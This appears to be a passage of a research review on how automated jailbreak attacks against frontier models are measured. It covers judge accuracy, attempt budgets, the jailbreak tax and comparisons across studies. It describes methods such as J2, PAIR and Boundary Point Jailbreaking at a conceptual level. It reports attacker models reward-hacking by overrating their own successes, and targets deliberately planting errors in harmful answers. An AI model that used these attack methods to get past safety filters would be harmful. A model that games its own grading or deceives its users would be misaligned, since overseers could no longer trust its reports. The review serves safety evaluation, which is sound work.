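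OpenAI also attacked Astra with its latest internal automated attackers before release. *Safety overview* (2026) says this was done to validate the improvements, but gives no success rates. Publishing these attackers' results on Astra alongside the previous attackers' results on GPT-5.6 would directly show how attack success changed when both the attackers and the target model were newer.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside comparison from August, tested models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It found none in the latest Claude and GPT models or in the earlier Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Because the threshold was so high, both generations scored zero, so the test can't show which is more robust.

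This result is also compatible with Franco's. TAP broke Opus 4.8 on 8.5% of requests, far below 75%. A model can resist every universal jailbreak that testers try and still give harmful answers to hundreds of individual requests. The leaderboard's searches did find universal jailbreaks in some other models, about ten times as many with expert guidance as with random search, so a search without expert help may miss many of them.

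Neither developers nor government testers seem to have published comparable success rates for automated jailbreak attackers against the latest releases, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Astra's September results are therefore among the newest available, and they come from the company that sells the model.

Nobody appears to have tested every pairing of attacker and target with frontier models in both roles. Panfilov and colleagues came closest, but they didn't use closed models as attackers. Outside researchers can't easily add them, because a closed model may generate attacks in one release and tend to refuse in the next.

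Developers are better placed to run these tests because they can make versions of their models that don't refuse. OpenAI has already used a helpful-only version of Astra to test its knowledge of biology. It could also have helpful-only versions of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each attack the ordinary versions of all three, using the same requests, judge and number of attempts. The nine success rates would show how much the attackers and targets had each improved, and which had improved faster.

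## Checks on the measurements: judges, budgets and the quality of jailbroken output

The nine success rates that OpenAI could measure would still depend on how a judge graded the answers. Researchers usually describe a judge's mistakes using precision, the share of the answers it flags that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that it flags.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with the majority votes of human graders on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so most of its errors were false positives. Three general chat models had similar or better precision (0.81 to 0.94) but much lower recall (0.06 to 0.65).

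The share of answers a judge flags equals the true share of harmful answers times the judge's recall, divided by its precision. If 40% of the answers were harmful, Gao's classifier would flag about 47%. A chat model with a precision of 0.9 would flag between 3% and 29%, depending on where its recall fell in that range. The choice of judge can therefore affect a study's measured success rate more than the choice of attacker.

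### Attackers that grade their own work

In the early J2 conversations, the attackers graded themselves. Kritz and colleagues read these conversations and found that many of the claimed successes contained no real harm. They call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the test without doing the task. J2 doesn't train its attackers, so their only incentive came from their instructions.

Outside judges fixed the inflated scores in J2, but the way they are used probably makes its success rates slightly too low. The search apparently stops as soon as GPT-4o marks an answer as a success. If the final judge then rejects that answer, the request counts as a failure even though the attacker had attempts left.

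### Why two measures of agreement differ

Hagendorff and colleagues measured how well their three judge models agreed on the 0-to-5 harm scores. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.883, which they call good to excellent, but the mean Cohen's kappa was 0.516, which they call moderate.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies and not from disagreement between the judges:

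ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance from disagreement)

Cohen's kappa measures how often two judges give exactly the same score, after allowing for the agreement that chance would produce. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose half the replies are refusals and half are full answers. One judge scores them 0 and 5, and the other scores them 0 and 4. The intraclass correlation is about 0.95 because the scores rise and fall together. But unweighted kappa is only 0.33, because the judges never give a full answer the same score and kappa counts any difference in scores as a complete disagreement. If only a 5 counts as a jailbreak, the first judge reports success on half the replies and the second on none.

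Hagendorff and colleagues count only a score of 5 as a success, so kappa is the more relevant of their two figures. But if all three judges must give a 5, any disagreement over that score counts as a failure. Because the judges agree only moderately, this rule would make the count stricter than most of them would have made it alone.

The check against human ratings gave an intraclass correlation of 0.925, but it provides limited evidence about the threshold. Top scores made up only about 2% to 8% of replies, depending on the subject, so the random sample of 100 graded replies would have contained only a handful of them. Grading 100 top-scoring replies would have tested the success rates much better.

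(It's also unclear what the reported ranges describe. The preprint says that agreement varied across the four attackers, and the published version gives the same numbers as variation across the three judges.)

### False positives and the attempt budget

A judge's false positives matter more when the attacker has many attempts, because a single wrong verdict counts the request as broken. Suppose a target never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the measured success rate would be 22% after 25 attempts and 60% after 90. The pooled 97.14% is based on 360 replies per request, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1% could produce false successes on 30% of requests. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower these figures.

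*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest test of this problem, with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack, including PAIR, GCG and Best-of-N. The four judges it tested did only slightly better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

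The coin-flip comparison is a bit unfair to the judges, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This removed most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right, so judges would do much better on everything an attack produces. But the flagged answers determine the success rate, so poor performance on them is still a serious problem.

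By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the answers flagged by StrongREJECT harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of its positives were correct. The paper reverses the two percentages, but the counts fit its statement that higher harm ratings were less common.

The correction lowered Best-of-N's success rate the most. In one comparison, its rate was the highest before the researchers adjusted for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. This casts some doubt on the 78% success rate that Kritz and colleagues quote for Best-of-N against Sonnet-3.5, although the audit targeted much weaker models and the judges differed.

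Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. One judge was right on 54% of all answers but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the two percentages should have been about the same. Franco's requirement that four of five judges agree is stricter than a single verdict, but it can't remove errors that all five share.

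*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. Most automated attacks stop at the first success to save money, so this would make them more expensive. Having people check one flagged answer per request would be cheaper, and would take perhaps a few days for J2's 200 requests.

### A better judge inside the attack

Panfilov and colleagues used different judges to guide attacks and to grade the results. During an attack, each unlocked attacker scored its own attempts, as J2 attackers had at first. Afterwards the HarmBench classifier graded every answer, including those the attacker had scored badly, so an attacker couldn't raise its success rate by overrating its own work.

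They then ran PAIR with two small attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and changed only the judge inside the attack. More capable judges agreed more closely with the HarmBench classifier. A better judge raised the success rate when only the message it ranked highest was counted, but made almost no difference when all 25 attempts were counted.

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the judge affects which message the attacker selects but not how good its messages are. This is slightly surprising, because PAIR gives the judge's scores back to the attacker, and better feedback should produce better messages. But it fits the earlier sign that much of PAIR's strength comes from starting over. Small attackers may also be unable to make much use of feedback. A reasoning model that works out why it failed, as o3 did in J2, might benefit more from a good judge, but nobody has repeated the experiment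 with such a model.

The result is reassuring for the capability comparison, because a weak attacker's poor judgement shouldn't have reduced its success over 25 attempts. But a real adversary with 25 answers to a dangerous technical question has to work out which one to trust, and the success rate over 25 attempts doesn't measure how hard that is.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can get a model to answer but also make its answers worse. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured it on five Anthropic models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026).

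The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which hide the request in a cipher, to five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology. The questions were harmless, so they could check the answers against a key. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, reasoning that a real adversary would do the same.

| Model | Average fall in score | Fall as a share of the normal score |
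|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.4 points | 33.1% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

Much of the difference comes from the ciphers. Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the question and so couldn't answer it. Jailbreaks without a cipher reduced the larger models' performance only slightly. The loss also varied by task, averaging 21.8% across the models on GPQA Diamond, which needs a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology benchmark that mostly tests recall.

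The best attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2% with maximum thinking. It automatically searches for text that gets a request past a developer's filters. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got 92% to 100% of the exchanges past Anthropic's filter, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less useful to an adversary, which seems right for models this capable.

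It's much less clear that the low tax applies to attacks written by another model, because none of the 28 jailbreaks needed a language model to write them. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier measurements by Nikolić and colleagues, who found a tax of over 90% in some cases for PAIR and TAP, on models including Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. A likely reason is that the attacker model rewrites the request, so the target may answer a vaguer or different question. A stronger target wouldn't necessarily fix that, because the lost detail never reaches it. Settling the question would require repeating the test with modern attackers and targets.

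### Does a persuaded attacker keep its skill?

The tax could also affect the attacker. A J2 attacker is itself a jailbroken model, and if the jailbreak made it less capable, its success rate would understate what the same model could do if it didn't refuse in the first place. Zhu and colleagues don't test this, because their jailbroken models only answered exam questions.

Their results give some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. Persuasion in plain language resembles the jailbreaks without ciphers, which reduced capable models' performance only slightly. However, longer jailbreaks tended to reduce performance more (a rank correlation of 0.69 between added length and lost performance), and a J2 attacker keeps a long persuasion conversation in its context while it works. Attacking also takes planning over many steps. In a preliminary test on a multi-step agentic task, a selection of the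 jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%, even though the model was a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training.

A direct test would give the same targets and budget to two versions of one attacker model, one that a person had persuaded to attack and one that the developer had trained without refusals. An easier version could use Panfilov and colleagues' unlocked open models, since anyone can also try to persuade the original models. Any gap in the results would combine lost ability with leftover reluctance, so the researchers would also have to record refusals.

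### Are the harmful answers correct?

Some models appear to comply with harmful requests but deliberately include errors in their answers, a behaviour that Panfilov and colleagues call strategic dishonesty. Harmless exam questions can't reveal whether a model does this. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some of their targets' answers by hand but say they can't confirm that the rest were accurate.

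*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, September 2026) proposes SEAV, a judge that checks whether an answer would work. SEAV splits the answer into steps, checks each one by searching the web, and then checks whether the steps are in a workable order. A model combines the findings into a score from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.25 counts as a jailbreak.

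They applied SEAV to answers that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks:

| Dataset | Labelled successes checked | Rejected by SEAV |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 34.7% |
| JBB | 51 | 51.0% |

If a study reported 80% success from one answer per request, a rejection rate of 22% would lower that to about 62%, and a rate of 51% would lower it to about 39%. With many attempts per request, the drop should be smaller, because one correct answer is enough. Nobody has regraded J2, Hagendorff and colleagues' conversations or the capability study this way, so the size of the correction for attacker models is unknown.

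Wu and colleagues also describe the rejections only as disagreements with the original labels, and no independent expert decided which judgments were right. On 262 answers with clear human labels, SEAV did about as well overall as StrongREJECT. It did better on 154 deliberately misleading answers, though it still counted 42.2% of them as jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% for StrongREJECT.

The 42.2% fell to 18.2% when Wu and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GLM-5 as the evaluator, so they seem too generous in calling their results stable across the evaluators they tried. SEAV can also pass instructions that are correct but too vague to follow. Still, it costs only about $200 per 1,000 answers, so regrading only the successes from an attacker study would be affordable.

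Judges like HarmBench's count a clear attempt to help as a successful jailbreak even if the help is wrong, so they are still useful to a developer checking whether its refusal training works. SEAV is better suited to estimating the danger to the public.

### Which success rates can be compared

The main studies differ on almost everything that affects a success rate.

| Study | Requests | Attempts per request | What counts as a success | Judge |
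|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (human attackers) | 240 from HarmBench | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | Both reviewers agree | A person, then GPT-4o |
| Kritz and colleagues (J2) | 200 from HarmBench | Up to 90 conversations in February | Passes both judges; top score from the second in February | GPT-4o, then GPT-4o again (February) or o3 (May) |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | 70 of their own | One ten-turn conversation per pairing; rates pool 4, 9 or 36 pairings | Average score of 5 out of 5 | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 |
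| Panfilov and colleagues | 50 from HarmBench | Up to 25 with each of four methods; best method counts | Target did the harmful thing or clearly tried | HarmBench classifier |
| Franco (TAP only) | 7,826 | Up to 36 messages | At least four of five judges agree | Five models |

J2's best result against GPT-4o, 97.5%, is close to Hagendorff and colleagues' 97.14% only by coincidence. The J2 figure is one attacker's success rate against one target over many conversations, while Hagendorff and colleagues pool 36 attacker-target pairings. They also decline to compare their rate with other studies.

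Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers can be ranked against each other, as can the J2 attackers from May, though differences in willingness still affect the J2 ranking. Franco's figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 can be compared with each other, but the Fable 5.1 figure involves a different attacker. A judge that is equally wrong about every attacker will distort the success rates more than the ranking. If one attacker's style fools the judge more often, the ranking can change too.

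J2 and the human red teamers who attacked GPT-4o worked from the same 200 requests, but different graders judged their results. Kritz and colleagues could remove that difference by having their staff grade a sample of results from each without knowing whether J2 or a human produced them.

Making the results of J2 and the capability study comparable would also take fairly little work. Kritz and colleagues tuned their February attackers on the first 50 standard HarmBench requests, apparently the same 50 that Panfilov and colleagues used. One judge could regrade both sets of saved answers, counting only successes within the same number of messages to the target.
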